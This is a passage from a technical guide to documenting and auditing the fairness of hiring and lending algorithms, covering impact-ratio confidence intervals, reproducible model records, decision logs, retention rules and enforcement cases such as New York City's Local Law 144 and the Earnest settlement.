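Suppose a model selects 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men. The impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80, exactly at the four-fifths threshold, but another 200 applicants would probably give a different ratio. A 95% confidence interval shows how much the ratio could vary by chance. If the analyst repeated the test many times with new applicants, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio.

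The usual formula works with the logarithm of the ratio. A ratio can't fall below 0 but has no upper limit, so chance errors in it are lopsided, and taking the logarithm makes them roughly symmetrical. For selection rates p₁ and p₂ among n₁ and n₂ applicants, the standard error of the logarithm is:

SE = √[(1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂)]

The 95% interval for the ratio R = p₁/p₂ then runs from

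R × e^(−1.96 × SE) to R × e^(1.96 × SE)

In the example, SE = √(0.6/40 + 0.5/50) = √0.025 = 0.158. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.310, so the interval runs from 0.80 × e^(−0.310) = 0.59 to 0.80 × e^(0.310) = 1.09. The table shows the effect of more applicants at the same selection rates.

| Applicants in each group | Impact ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.59 to 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.73 to 0.88 |
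| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.78 to 0.83 |

With 100 applicants in each group, the data are compatible with either a severe disadvantage for women or none. With 10,000 in each group, chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap, but the true ratio could still be above or below 0.8, which is a good reason not to treat 0.8 as a pass mark.

The formula gives Asian applicants in PwC's table a ratio of 0.815, with an interval of 0.804 to 0.826. The interval allows only for chance, so a very large sample can make a narrow pass like this one look more certain than it is. Repeat applications would widen the interval, to between 0.79 and 0.84 if everyone had applied four times, and the missing race data add further uncertainty.

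The formula fails if the model selected nobody in one of the groups, because it would then divide by zero. It also assumes that the analyst chose the two groups before seeing the results, whereas New York's method divides by the highest selection rate.

Fairlearn estimates intervals by bootstrapping. The software draws many new samples from the test data, each the same size as the original, and the same person can appear more than once in a sample. It recalculates the measure for each sample and reports the range of the results. Fairlearn's *Confidence Interval Estimation* describes about 100 repetitions as reasonable in practice. That is too few for a 95% interval, because only two or three of the 100 results would lie beyond each end.

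The example in Fairlearn's guide could mislead someone who copies it. It has 18 people in two groups, and the model selects 5 of the 7 people in one group (71%). The reported range of 50% to 89% covers only the middle 68% of the results, so an analyst who labelled it a 95% interval would greatly understate the uncertainty.

Bootstrapping Fairlearn's own ratio can give a misleading interval because the software divides the lower rate by the higher one in every new sample, so no result can exceed 1. If a model selects 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the log formula gives an upper limit of 1.09, so equal treatment is plausible. Fairlearn's interval would stop at or below 1 even if the model treated both groups identically. The analyst should instead divide the women's rate by the men's in every sample.

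Overlapping error bars can also mislead many readers into concluding that a gap between groups could easily be chance. With 200 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, the interval is 33% to 47% for women and 43% to 57% for men. These intervals overlap, but the interval for the ratio of the two rates, 0.64 to 0.996, just excludes equality. A chart meant to compare groups should therefore show the ratio's interval. EquiBoots' *Bootstrap Estimate Evaluation* describes a newer toolkit that plots the whole spread of bootstrapped ratios. According to Fairlearn's reference page, the Fairlearn function that draws error bars takes intervals the analyst has already calculated, so the file should name the method used to calculate them.

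### What to save beside an image

An exported image of two bars, 47% for women and 48% for men, leaves out nearly everything an auditor needs to check it. The table shows what the vendor could store alongside the chart for test R-118. The whole test is invented, including the cut-off and the excluded cases.

| Missing from the image | Why it matters | What to save |
|---|---|---|
| Sample sizes | The same bars could represent 100 people or 100,000 | 555 of 1,181 women and 667 of 1,390 men; ratio 0.979, interval 0.90 to 1.06 |
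| Threshold | Another cut-off would give other rates | Release 4.2, recommending scores of 0.50 or more |
| Data version | A later extract may contain different applicants | Name, date and digital fingerprint of the test file |
| Excluded cases | Exclusions may affect one group more than another | 64 applications without a stated sex, 29 of them recommended |
| Definitions | A reader may take the wrong outcome as favourable, or turn the ratio round | Recommendation for interview is favourable; women's rate divided by men's |
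| Software and settings | Tools calculate ratios and intervals differently | Fairlearn 0.14.0, the script, the interval method and any random seed |
| Approval | Annex IV requires signed test reports | Report R-118, signed by M. Keller on 9 November 2026 |

The vendor should put the test number on the image itself. People copy charts into slides and emails, and without a number readers may not be able to tell which release a chart describes. The figures on an interactive dashboard depend on the filters someone has chosen, so a screenshot should come with those filters and the table of counts.

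### How practitioners use the tools

*Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) summarises several studies of fairness toolkits that predate most current releases. Richardson and colleagues interviewed 20 machine-learning practitioners about tools such as Aequitas and Google's Fairness Indicators, and concluded that the tools should support more kinds of model and fit better into existing work. Another study, based on interviews with 11 practitioners, found that beginners struggled and wanted teaching material inside the toolkit. A third used interviews with 33 practitioners in ten teams at three organisations to examine how they evaluated fairness. These studies are now mainly of historical interest, and their samples were too small to show how common any problem was.

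*Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025), another interview study, links how practitioners test for fairness to the tools available to them, but cautions against applying this to the whole industry. Fairlearn's documentation now includes more guidance on choosing measures and on a model's social setting. That may help with the beginners' complaint, though these studies did not test this.

More recent interviews by Black and colleagues, covering organisations with long experience of testing, show that access to the results can be a bigger obstacle than the software. Many lenders kept demographic data away from the staff who built their models, to avoid any suspicion that race had influenced the design. Some also hid the test results. One engineer described colleagues who had to change a model after a bad result but didn't know what to change, because they weren't allowed to see the analysis.

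One lender let its modellers run an automatic bias estimator during development without seeing anyone's race or ethnicity. It limited the number of runs, because a modeller who tried 150 versions could infer demographic information from the results. Other firms let a single team finish its best model and then test it for disparate impact. A vendor of hiring software could adopt either arrangement, but should record who saw each chart and at what stage of development.

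The interviewees also described gaps that charts would not show. One engineer said lenders mostly tested for race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that, although the law covers other characteristics. Black and colleagues recruited participants partly through their own professional networks and interviewed them before the federal effects test for lending ended in July 2026. Some lenders may have cut back their testing since then.

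## Keeping a model record that can be rerun, with logs of its decisions

An auditor who doubts a chart will want to reproduce its numbers. The auditor can repeat the test on predictions the vendor stored at the time, rerun the stored model to generate the predictions again, or retrain the model from its data. The costs below are rough estimates for a small model like the CV screener.

| What the auditor repeats | What the vendor must have kept | What a match establishes | Cost |
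|---|---|---|---|
| The test, on stored predictions | One row per applicant, with score, recommendation, sex and recruiter's rating; the test script | The reported rates follow from those rows | Minutes, and a file of under a megabyte |
| The predictions, from the stored model | Also the model file, the CVs, the code that turns CVs into inputs, and the software environment | Release 4.2 produced those rows | Hours to a few days, and several gigabytes |
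| The training | Also the training data with labels and groups, the settings and the seeds | The documented method leads to a model like this one | Days to weeks, and personal data held for years |

An auditor usually needs the stored predictions and some evidence that release 4.2 made them. Regenerating a random sample of the predictions is enough to provide that evidence. If 2% of the stored rows were false, regenerating 150 of them would expose at least one false row with a probability of 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%. Retraining the model is rarely worthwhile just to confirm a figure. It matters more when the dispute is about how the vendor built the model, for instance if a plaintiff argues that a different constraint would have served the employer equally well.

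A vendor that builds on another company's language model may be unable to reproduce its past results, because suppliers retire old versions and the same CV can get a different answer on a second call. The vendor should store every prompt and response with the supplier's version name, since the stored responses may be all an auditor can test.

### A manifest for release 4.2

A manifest lists every item needed for a rerun, with enough detail to find the right copy of each. This one is for test R-118 of the running example, and its new details are invented.

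| Item | Entry | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | Release 4.2, fingerprint 3f9a…c21e | Another release would give other scores |
| Code commit | 8d41f7c, with no unsaved edits | Identifies the exact training code |
| Training data | Snapshot of 3 August 2026, 48,210 past applications, fingerprint 77b0…9ad4 | The live database has changed since |
| Labels | Recruiters' ratings, second version of the rating guide | Decides who counts as qualified |
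| Test data | Snapshot of 2 November 2026, 2,635 applications, 64 of them without a stated sex | Explains why the results cover 2,571 people |
| Features | 38 inputs, listed in a file under the same commit; sex used in training only | Shows whether the model could see sex or a close substitute |
| Software environment | Stored image with Python, Fairlearn 0.14.0 and every other library | A library update can change the results |
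| Random seeds | 17 for splitting the data, 2026 for training | Needed to repeat the training |
| Fairness constraint | Demographic parity by sex; grid search over 40 candidates; both rates within one percentage point of the overall rate | States what the vendor asked the software to do |
| Candidate results | Accuracy and rates for all 40, measured on separate validation data | Shows which alternatives existed |
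| Threshold | Recommend at a score of 0.50 or more | Turns scores into decisions |
| Test script | Under the same commit, with its output file | Defines the rates and the interval |
| Stored predictions | 2,635 rows, fingerprint c5e2…08f1 | The cheapest rerun starts here |
| Results | 555 of 1,181 women and 667 of 1,390 men; ratio 0.979, interval 0.90 to 1.06; 2,009 of 2,571 right | The figures under audit |
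| Approval | M. Keller, 9 November 2026; next review by 9 May 2027 | Names someone who can answer questions |

The validation data matter because, if the vendor had picked the winning model on the test data, that choice would itself have made the two selection rates close, and the ratio of 0.979 would be weak evidence about new applicants.

A fingerprint proves that a file is the original, but it can't be used to recover a lost one. It also changes if someone only sorts the rows or saves the file in another format, so the vendor should keep the original file untouched and work on copies.

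### What the tracking tools capture

Software can fill in most of the manifest while the developer works. An experiment tracker such as MLflow records the settings and results of each training run, and a model registry keeps the numbered versions of the finished model. DVC tracks versions of the data, as Git does for code. A software bill of materials lists a program's components, and two common formats for it, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and datasets.

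| Tool | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| MLflow tracking | Settings, measures and output files of each run, usually with the code commit | Edits the developer hadn't committed; the data themselves, unless someone stores them |
| MLflow registry | Model versions, with labels for the one in use | Why someone approved a version, and cut-offs set in other software |
| DVC | Data versions by fingerprint, and the steps that link data to results | The full software environment, and the legal basis for keeping the data |
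| CycloneDX | Libraries and versions; optional fields for test results by group and fairness assessments | Anything in the optional fields that nobody enters |
| SPDX | Libraries and licences; optional fields for settings, decision thresholds and known bias in a dataset | The same |

Software seldom fills in the optional fields automatically. In the credit-scoring trial by Cilla Ugarte and colleagues, described in the section on technical documentation, the automatic bill of materials listed the library scikit-learn 1.3.0 and 12 dependencies. Other automatic probes recorded the library functions that the training script called, the operating system, the graphics hardware and the carbon emissions. None of the seven kinds of probe is specifically for random seeds, and the design leaves monitoring after the sale to other software.

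None of these tools records by default what a recruiter did with a recommendation. They track a model up to its release, so the employer has to keep a decision log to record what happens afterward.

### Why retraining can change the fairness results

Training a model often involves random choices, such as how to split the data, which weights to start from and what order to process the examples in. Training again with the same seed, the number that fixes these choices, can still produce a different result. Graphics processors run many calculations at once, and the order in which they add numbers can change the rounding. Library updates and deleted records can also change the result.

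Small changes like these can alter fairness without changing accuracy. Suppose a retrained screener no longer recommends 40 women who were just above the cut-off, 20 of them qualified and 20 not. It makes 20 new mistakes and corrects 20 old ones, so accuracy stays at 78.1%. But the selection rate for women drops from 47.0% to 43.6% (515 / 1,181), and the impact ratio drops from 0.979 to 0.909.

In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* (2021), Shangshu Qian and colleagues repeatedly trained neural networks with the same data, settings, software, hardware and seed, using 22 bias-reduction methods and five baselines without them. Fairness still varied by up to 12.6% between supposedly identical runs. Most of the bias-reduction methods had some side effect, such as lower accuracy or more variation. The researchers also surveyed fairness papers and found that only 34.4% had used several identical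 runs to evaluate their approach.

Prakhar Ganesh and colleagues (2023) separated the sources of randomness in neural network training. The order of the training examples mattered most, and the variation came mainly from unstable results for under-represented groups. Changing the order for a single pass through the data shifted accuracy between groups while barely affecting overall performance.

A. Feder Cooper and colleagues (2024) instead trained many models on random resamples of the same dataset. For some people, the models' predictions differed so much that the decision was effectively arbitrary. Resampling affects simple models too, while seeds and hardware affect them much less. If the CV screener uses a simple model, its grid search could give the same result on every run but a different one after a new split of the data.

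A vendor can record the variation by choosing a set of seeds in advance, retraining with each one and reporting every result. For the screener, 20 retrainings might give the following invented figures.

| Measure on the test data | Lowest | Median | Highest | Release 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio for women | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.979 |
| Qualified women recommended | 66.8% | 69.5% | 72.3% | 70.0% |
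| Applicants classified correctly | 77.5% | 78.0% | 78.6% | 78.1% |

This range shows how much the ratio depends on chance in training, while the confidence interval of 0.90 to 1.06 shows how much it depends on which applicants were in the test. The file should give both. An auditor who retrains the model should expect a ratio within the range, rather than an exact copy of release 4.2.

The vendor can legitimately release the fairest of the 20 models, because a stored model no longer changes and a fairer one is a real improvement. But part of that model's advantage will be luck with these test applicants. If luck alone produced a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points in the share of qualified women recommended, the best of 20 models would score about 2.8 points above average without being any better. The vendor should therefore test the chosen model again on fresh data.

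### What a decision log entry needs

A model record covers what the software can do, and a decision log adds what happened to each applicant. A complete log entry for a rejected applicant in Denver might look like this.

| Field | Invented entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Application | DEN-04417 | Links to demographic answers stored elsewhere |
| Input reference | Location and fingerprint of the CV as the model read it | Rerunning or correcting the decision |
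| Model version | Release 4.2 | Finding the right manifest |
| Score and threshold | 0.47, cut-off 0.50 | Testing other cut-offs |
| Output | Not recommended, 12 January 2027 | Selection rate of the model |
| Human action | Recruiter 07 read the CV on 14 January and agreed: no payroll experience | Showing whether people or software decided |
| Final outcome | Rejected, 15 January | Selection rate of the whole process |
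| Notice sent | 2 February, by email | Proof that the employer met the 30-day limit |

Many logs would end at the model's output, so an auditor could test only the model. Suppose recruiters interview 90% of the men the screener recommends, 75% of the women it recommends, and nobody else. They would then interview 600 of 1,390 men and 416 of 1,181 women. The impact ratio would be 0.979 for recommendations but 0.816 for interviews, and an auditor could calculate the second figure only if the log also recorded the human action and the final outcome.

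The log should also list the applicants the software never scored and the reason for each, because the Workday case depends partly on this kind of record.

The AI Act leaves the contents of decision logs largely open. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically so that people can identify risks and monitor the system, but it prescribes specific fields only for remote biometric identification. US state law is more demanding in some respects. Zweifel-Keegan explains that Californians with a right of access can ask for the specific output about them, how the system produced it and how the business used it.

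Colorado may go further. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would require an employer to tell a rejected applicant their score if it was a principal reason for the rejection. On request, the employer would also have to hand over all the inputs about that applicant. If the applicant corrects an error and asks for reconsideration, the employer would have to rerun the decision process with the corrected data, which it could not do properly if the vendor had replaced release 4.2 and kept no copy.

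After a human review, the same draft would require a record of:

- the reviewer's identity, authority and training
- the times of the review
- the evidence available, including anything the applicant sent
- the reviewer's access to the system's intended use, limits, inputs and main factors
- whether the reviewer approved, changed or overrode the result, with written reasons.

The attorney general has since revised this draft, so employers should check these details against the final rules.

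Anyone who can edit a log can make it look better before an audit. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) describes a ledger that makes such edits detectable. The software signs a record of each decision, combines the hashes of a batch of records into a single signed hash, and links it to the previous batch. An auditor can then check one decision without downloading the rest. According to the paper, this check requires about three extra hashes for 10,000 records, but a standard tree of this design, with 32 branches at each node, would need up to 93, or about three kilobytes. The prototype processed 4,120 records a second in a test on synthetic credit applicants, far more than an employer needs.

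Kareem and Çeliktaş assume that whoever issues the packets is honest. The ledger can show that nobody changed an entry later, but a false entry gets the same valid signature as a true one. An employer could get much of the ledger's benefit by sending a daily fingerprint of its log to an outside party.

### How long to keep the records

The periods below are minimums, except under the GDPR, which sets a limit. A charge, complaint or lawsuit usually extends them.

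| Law | Records | Period | What requires an update | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 18 | Vendor's technical documentation and declaration of conformity | 10 years after the system goes on the market | Relevant changes; a substantial modification needs a new conformity assessment | From 2 December 2027 for hiring |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Automatic logs under the vendor's or employer's control | As long as suits the system's purpose, at least six months | Continuous | As above |
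| AI Act, Article 72 | Vendor's post-market monitoring data | No fixed period; monitoring lasts for the system's lifetime | Continuous | As above |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Fundamental rights impact assessment (not the private employer) | No fixed period | Any listed element changes | As above |
| GDPR | Personal data | No longer than necessary | Review of the impact assessment when the risk changes | In force |
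| Colorado SB 26-189 | Vendor's version identifiers, changelogs, documentation and update notices | Three years after creating the record | Notice of material updates within a reasonable time | From 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Employer's proof of compliance | Three years after the decision | None fixed | As above |
| California privacy rules | Every version of the risk assessment | Five years or as long as the processing lasts, whichever is longer | Review every three years; update within 45 days of a material change | In force |
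| California employment rules | Data the system used or produced | Four years after the record or the decision, whichever is later | None fixed | In force |
| Federal employment rules | Personnel and hiring records | One year | None fixed | In force; EEOC changes proposed |
| New York City | Published audit summary | Six months after the last use | New audit every year | In force |
| Regulation B | Credit applications and the information used to judge them | 25 months after notifying the applicant; generally 12 for business credit | None fixed | In force |

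The Colorado periods come from the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, and the periods for California's risk assessments come from National Law Review's *California’s ADMT Regulations* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July amendment did not change the duty to update fundamental rights assessments.

Several of these retention periods don't match. A vendor in Germany must keep its documentation for ten years, but the logs may be deleted after six months. An inspector in the third year could then have a full description of the screener but no record of whom it rejected. Six months covers most individual disputes, since a rejected applicant in Germany normally has two months to complain to the employer and three more to sue. But a yearly fairness test would be missing half its data. The employer should therefore calculate the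 group totals at least twice a year, before it deletes the entries.

In Colorado, a vendor's duty to keep records can end before the employer's does. If the vendor writes the documentation for a release in January 2027, it may be free to delete that documentation in January 2030. An employer that used the release to reject someone in December 2029 must keep its own records until December 2032. A contract should therefore require the vendor to keep each release for at least three years after the employer's last decision with it, or four years if the employer also hires in California.

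Lenders have a similar gap because Regulation B lets them discard most consumer applications after 25 months, but an applicant has five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender that deletes applications as soon as it can could be sued over its model's decisions for almost three more years without having the applications the model scored.

Missing logs are also hard to fix. According to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, until 2030 Colorado's attorney general must generally give a company 60 days to correct a violation, but only if correction is possible and the company didn't violate the law knowingly or repeatedly. An employer can send a late notice in that time, but it can't recover a score that nobody stored.

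### When records have to be deleted

Keeping all the data would make reruns easy but would probably break European law. The GDPR limits how long an organisation may hold personal data and gives people a right to erasure. The employer can refuse an erasure request for data it needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a claim, so it can keep the decision log for a time. The vendor has a much weaker case for keeping 48,210 old applications so that someone might retrain the model.

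The ethnicity labels can be kept for the shortest time, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) still requires the employer to delete them once it has corrected any bias. Before deleting them, the employer should have a second person rerun the script and sign the result, because nobody can independently check it afterwards.

Deletion also makes correct figures look wrong. Suppose 30 women whom the model had recommended have their records erased from the test data. A recount gives 525 of 1,151 women, or 45.6%, and an impact ratio of 0.951 instead of 0.979. The test file's fingerprint no longer matches the recorded one. An auditor might suspect tampering unless the vendor kept a deletion record with the date, the number of rows, the totals by group and outcome, and the new fingerprint. If those totals are small enough to identify someone, the vendor should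 merge them with totals from other deletions.

Copies of deleted data can remain in places that are easy to overlook. DVC keeps old versions of a dataset until someone removes them, and an experiment tracker may hold a copy of every test file. The trained model usually remains too, and the European Data Protection Board said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. Before archiving release 4.2 for ten years, the vendor should therefore assess whether anyone could extract applicants' details from it.

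### When to test again

The simplest trigger for a new test is a calendar date, as in New York's yearly audit. Changes to the system matter more, but testing after every software patch would be wasteful. A vendor can instead run the stored test CVs through the old and new releases and count the decisions that differ. If all 2,571 decisions stay the same, the results of test R-118 still hold for those applicants. If 60 differ, the vendor needs a new test even when the selection rates look the same, because 30 women may have lost a recommendation while 30 others gained one.

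The saved comparison is also good evidence of whether an update was material under Colorado law. A vendor there must tell employers about a material update, which the Colorado General Assembly defines as one that the vendor knows, or should know, is likely to materially affect the system's outputs, performance or intended use. The definition covers changes to model parameters and default settings but not bug fixes without such an effect. The law only requires notice within a reasonable time, which might be after the change, so the contract's clause on advance notice still matters.

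| Event | What to do |
|---|---|
| New release, library upgrade or new version of a supplier's model | Compare decisions on the stored CVs, then run a full test if any differ |
| New cut-off | Recalculate the rates from the stored scores |
| New country or type of job | Test on applicants from that country or for that job |
| Impact ratio outside its expected range, or a sudden change in how often recruiters override the model | Check the logs for the cause, then test the model and the interviews separately |
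| Complaint or other sign of discrimination | Preserve the release and its logs before changing anything |

In the last case, preserving the release comes first because an urgent repair can destroy the evidence. Under the AI Act, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights can count as a serious incident if the system caused it. Once the high-risk duties apply, the vendor will normally have to report such an incident within 15 days of learning about it. The vendor must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes.

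## How auditors and regulators have checked these records

An examiner compares the audit file with evidence its authors didn't choose. Agencies rarely publish the details, so the example below is invented. In autumn 2027, a state civil-rights agency examines how the employer's US offices screened applicants for office jobs between January and June.

### From request to finding

The examiner first sets the scope, which here is release 4.2, office jobs and a six-month period. If the scope covered every job the employer fills, a gap in one kind of job might not show up in the average.

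The document request covers the decision log, the technical documentation, every test report for the release and the recruiters' instructions. It should also cover the raw list of applications from the careers website, because the people who keep the decision log don't control that list. In New York City, DCWP enforces the hiring-tool law. According to WilmerHale, it may open a case with a request for information or a cease-and-desist notice, and its commissioner can issue subpoenas. WilmerHale advises companies to decide in advance who will respond and which records to preserve.

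The examiner then checks whether a sample of the log's entries is true. Suppose that, according to the log, a recruiter read the CVs of all 60 rejected applicants in the sample, but the system's access records show that nobody opened six of them. The error rate in the sample is 10%, and the rate in the whole log is probably between 5% and 20%.

A sample from the log can't include applicants who are missing from it, so the examiner starts with the careers website's list of applicants and looks for each one in the log. This turns up 200 missing people, 160 of them women. The software couldn't read their CVs, so it never scored them, and no recruiter saw them.

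| Source of the count | Men recommended | Women recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision log | 480 of 1,000 (48.0%) | 470 of 1,000 (47.0%) | 0.979 |
| Careers website | 480 of 1,040 (46.2%) | 470 of 1,160 (40.5%) | 0.878 |

The employer's arithmetic was right, but its log left out the people whom the system had served worst.

The examiner interviews recruiters before showing them these results and asks one to process an application on the live system. If the recruiter opens only the recommended CVs, the examiner has an explanation for the six unopened ones.

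The employer should get a chance to correct mistakes in the draft findings. The false entries about human review are a fault in the records, whatever the selection rates are. The ratio of 0.878 doesn't prove discrimination, but the employer now has to explain why the unreadable CVs came mostly from women. A sensible remedy would require recruiters to read the 200 applications, the vendor to fix the software, and the employer to correct its figures and report back by a set date.

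### What access allows, and who pays

The examiner in this example had the applicant data. Many auditors have less.

| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can check | What the auditor can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Published summary | Arithmetic, dates and missing categories | Whether the counts are true |
| Permission to submit queries | Whether one changed detail alters the result | How the model treated real applicants |
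| Applicant data and logs | Selection rates, missing people and other cut-offs | Whether the vendor could have built a fairer model |
| Data, model and code | All of these, by rerunning and retraining | Decisions that people made outside the system and didn't record |

An auditor who can only query the model might submit 500 pairs of CVs that are identical except that one applicant has a German name and the other a Turkish name. Suppose the model treats both CVs alike in 485 pairs, recommends only the applicant with the German name in 12, and recommends only the one with the Turkish name in 3. If the model favoured neither kind of name, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. This is moderate evidence that names affect the model's recommendations, though the two applicants were treated differently in only 3% of the pairs.

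New York's law doesn't guarantee an auditor access to the model. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, explains that the city can regulate employers but not vendors based elsewhere, and that employers and their auditors typically lack direct access to the vendor's software and training data.

The employer or the vendor usually pays the auditor. The city's independence rule allows this fee but forbids other financial interests, so an auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on this comes from pollution control. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors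 were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so the source of the fee may explain only part of the effect.

A city could copy the design by assigning auditors from a pool and having a second auditor recalculate a random share of the tables. Until a city does this, the audit file should state the auditor's fee, who chose the auditor, and any other work the auditor does for the employer or vendor. Public examiners don't depend on a client, but their need for a budget proved to be a problem in New York.

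### What outsiders found in New York

In October and November 2023, a few months after the city's law took effect, 155 Cornell University students looked for the documents it requires. They searched the websites of 391 employers, and their pages on LinkedIn and Indeed, for up to 30 minutes per employer.

| Employers | Checked | Audit reports found | Notices to applicants found |
|---|---|---|---|
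| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or restaurants. It also included employers the researchers already knew had posted audits, which probably raised the share with reports.

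Outsiders can't tell from these low numbers whether the other employers broke the law. An employer with no visible report might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, a judgement the law leaves largely to employers. It might never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might have sent its notices by email, hidden the report in an obscure part of its website, or commissioned an audit and kept it private. Some of these are violations and others aren't. Of the 267 employers with jobs in the city, 14 posted audits. That could be every employer that used a covered tool, or only 10% of them if 140 did. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

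They also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but avoided them for New York jobs to comply with the law. If many employers did the same, the law would have changed hiring without producing any audits.

The published results were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Nearly 98% were above that threshold, although the paper elsewhere gives 96%. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, breach the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Before the students began their search, one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. It didn't reply when the researchers asked about the report, but may have removed it because it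 no longer used the tool in New York. Readers can't assume that the posted audits are typical, although none of this proves that employers hide bad ones.

Employers have a financial reason not to publish their audit results. According to Wright and colleagues, a year of daily fines at the maximum rate would total $547,500, and a discrimination lawsuit that relied on a published table could cost far more.

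### The state's audit of the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. Nelson Mullins' *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) identifies the review as Audit Report 2024-N-6.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The state's auditors tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's information line. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the auditors' calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

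New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. None of these is a ruling, and one company could account for several, but the gap is large for two teams reading the same documents. DCWP hadn't used its own enforcement workbook for the review or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help with technical questions.

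The 32 companies both teams looked at came from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union about employers that had posted audits. The list therefore could not include the worst cases, which were employers that used a covered tool and posted nothing.

DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to do much more than answer complaints. The first point is weak, because an agency that most callers can't reach will have little evidence of non-compliance. DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt report that it agreed to track complaints, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, consult the technology office, and use interviews, demonstrations of the tools and system documents in its investigations. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up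 a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the state had identified.

Sources disagree on whether DCWP may look for violations without a complaint. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no power to do so, while the Comptroller concluded that the law allows it and that the agency rarely tries. The Comptroller's reading fits better with DCWP's review of 32 companies on its own initiative.

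The agency has become more active since Sam Levine took over as commissioner in January 2026, but mostly in other areas. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (April 2026) describes cases about delivery workers' pay and illegal fees charged by employment agencies, one of which led to a judgment of more than $2.2 million in civil penalties. None of these cases concerned the hiring-tool law. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. By November, according to WilmerHale, DCWP had more staff and a new research and analytics division. Employers in New York should therefore prepare for closer checks than the 32 companies received.

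The city's own records have similar gaps. A separate follow-up by the Comptroller found that New York still has no complete inventory of the AI tools its agencies use, according to City & State (2026). An examiner would ask a company for this kind of inventory at the start of an examination.

### Earnest: a lender's files in Massachusetts

State investigators looked much further into the records of Earnest, which mainly makes and refinances student loans. On 10 July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced that Earnest would pay $2.5 million (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The agreement, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, sets out the investigators' allegations. Earnest denied them and admitted nothing.

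Several allegations came from comparing written policies with what staff did. One policy required staff to certify to the compliance officer that each new lending criterion met the company's fair-lending rules, but the officer never received a certificate. Another required senior approval for any exception to the model's recommendation. In practice, until 2018, underwriters could override the model at their discretion, and the company had no procedure for recording why. Internal chats showed underwriters unsure what to decide and discussing individual colleagues' biases.

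Earnest's adverse action notices were also allegedly wrong. Employees chose the reasons from a drop-down menu that sometimes lacked educational factors the models used, such as the applicant's type of degree. When the true reason wasn't on the menu, they picked another. Later, a program generated the reasons. When it failed to produce one, an employee had to work out why the model had refused the applicant without being able to see how it had reached that decision. An examiner could find the factors missing from the menu by comparing it with the list of model inputs.

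The attorney general also alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. Until September 2017, one model used the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, which allegedly penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. The agreement gives no approval rates by race, so a reader can't judge the size of the gap.

The records that Earnest must now keep come close to a specification for a lender's audit file.

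| Record | Required contents |
|---|---|
| Inventory of models, updated at least yearly | Training algorithm, training and test data, settings, dates of use and fair-lending test results |
| Inventory of automatic refusal rules | Features, thresholds, dates of use and test results |
| Data on each application | Inputs, the model's prediction, how staff used it, the decision, the price and any later missed payments |
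| Fair-lending tests | Yearly, and after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee |
| Records of each decision | Kept for four years |

Earnest has 180 days to review its own compliance, 90 more to correct any faults, and another 60 to report. It must then report every year for three years and hand over raw data about Massachusetts customers on request. It must keep decision records for four years, which is a year shorter than the five-year limit for applicants to sue under federal lending law.

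The list of data on each application doesn't include race, so anyone repeating the fair-lending tests would have to infer it or find it elsewhere.

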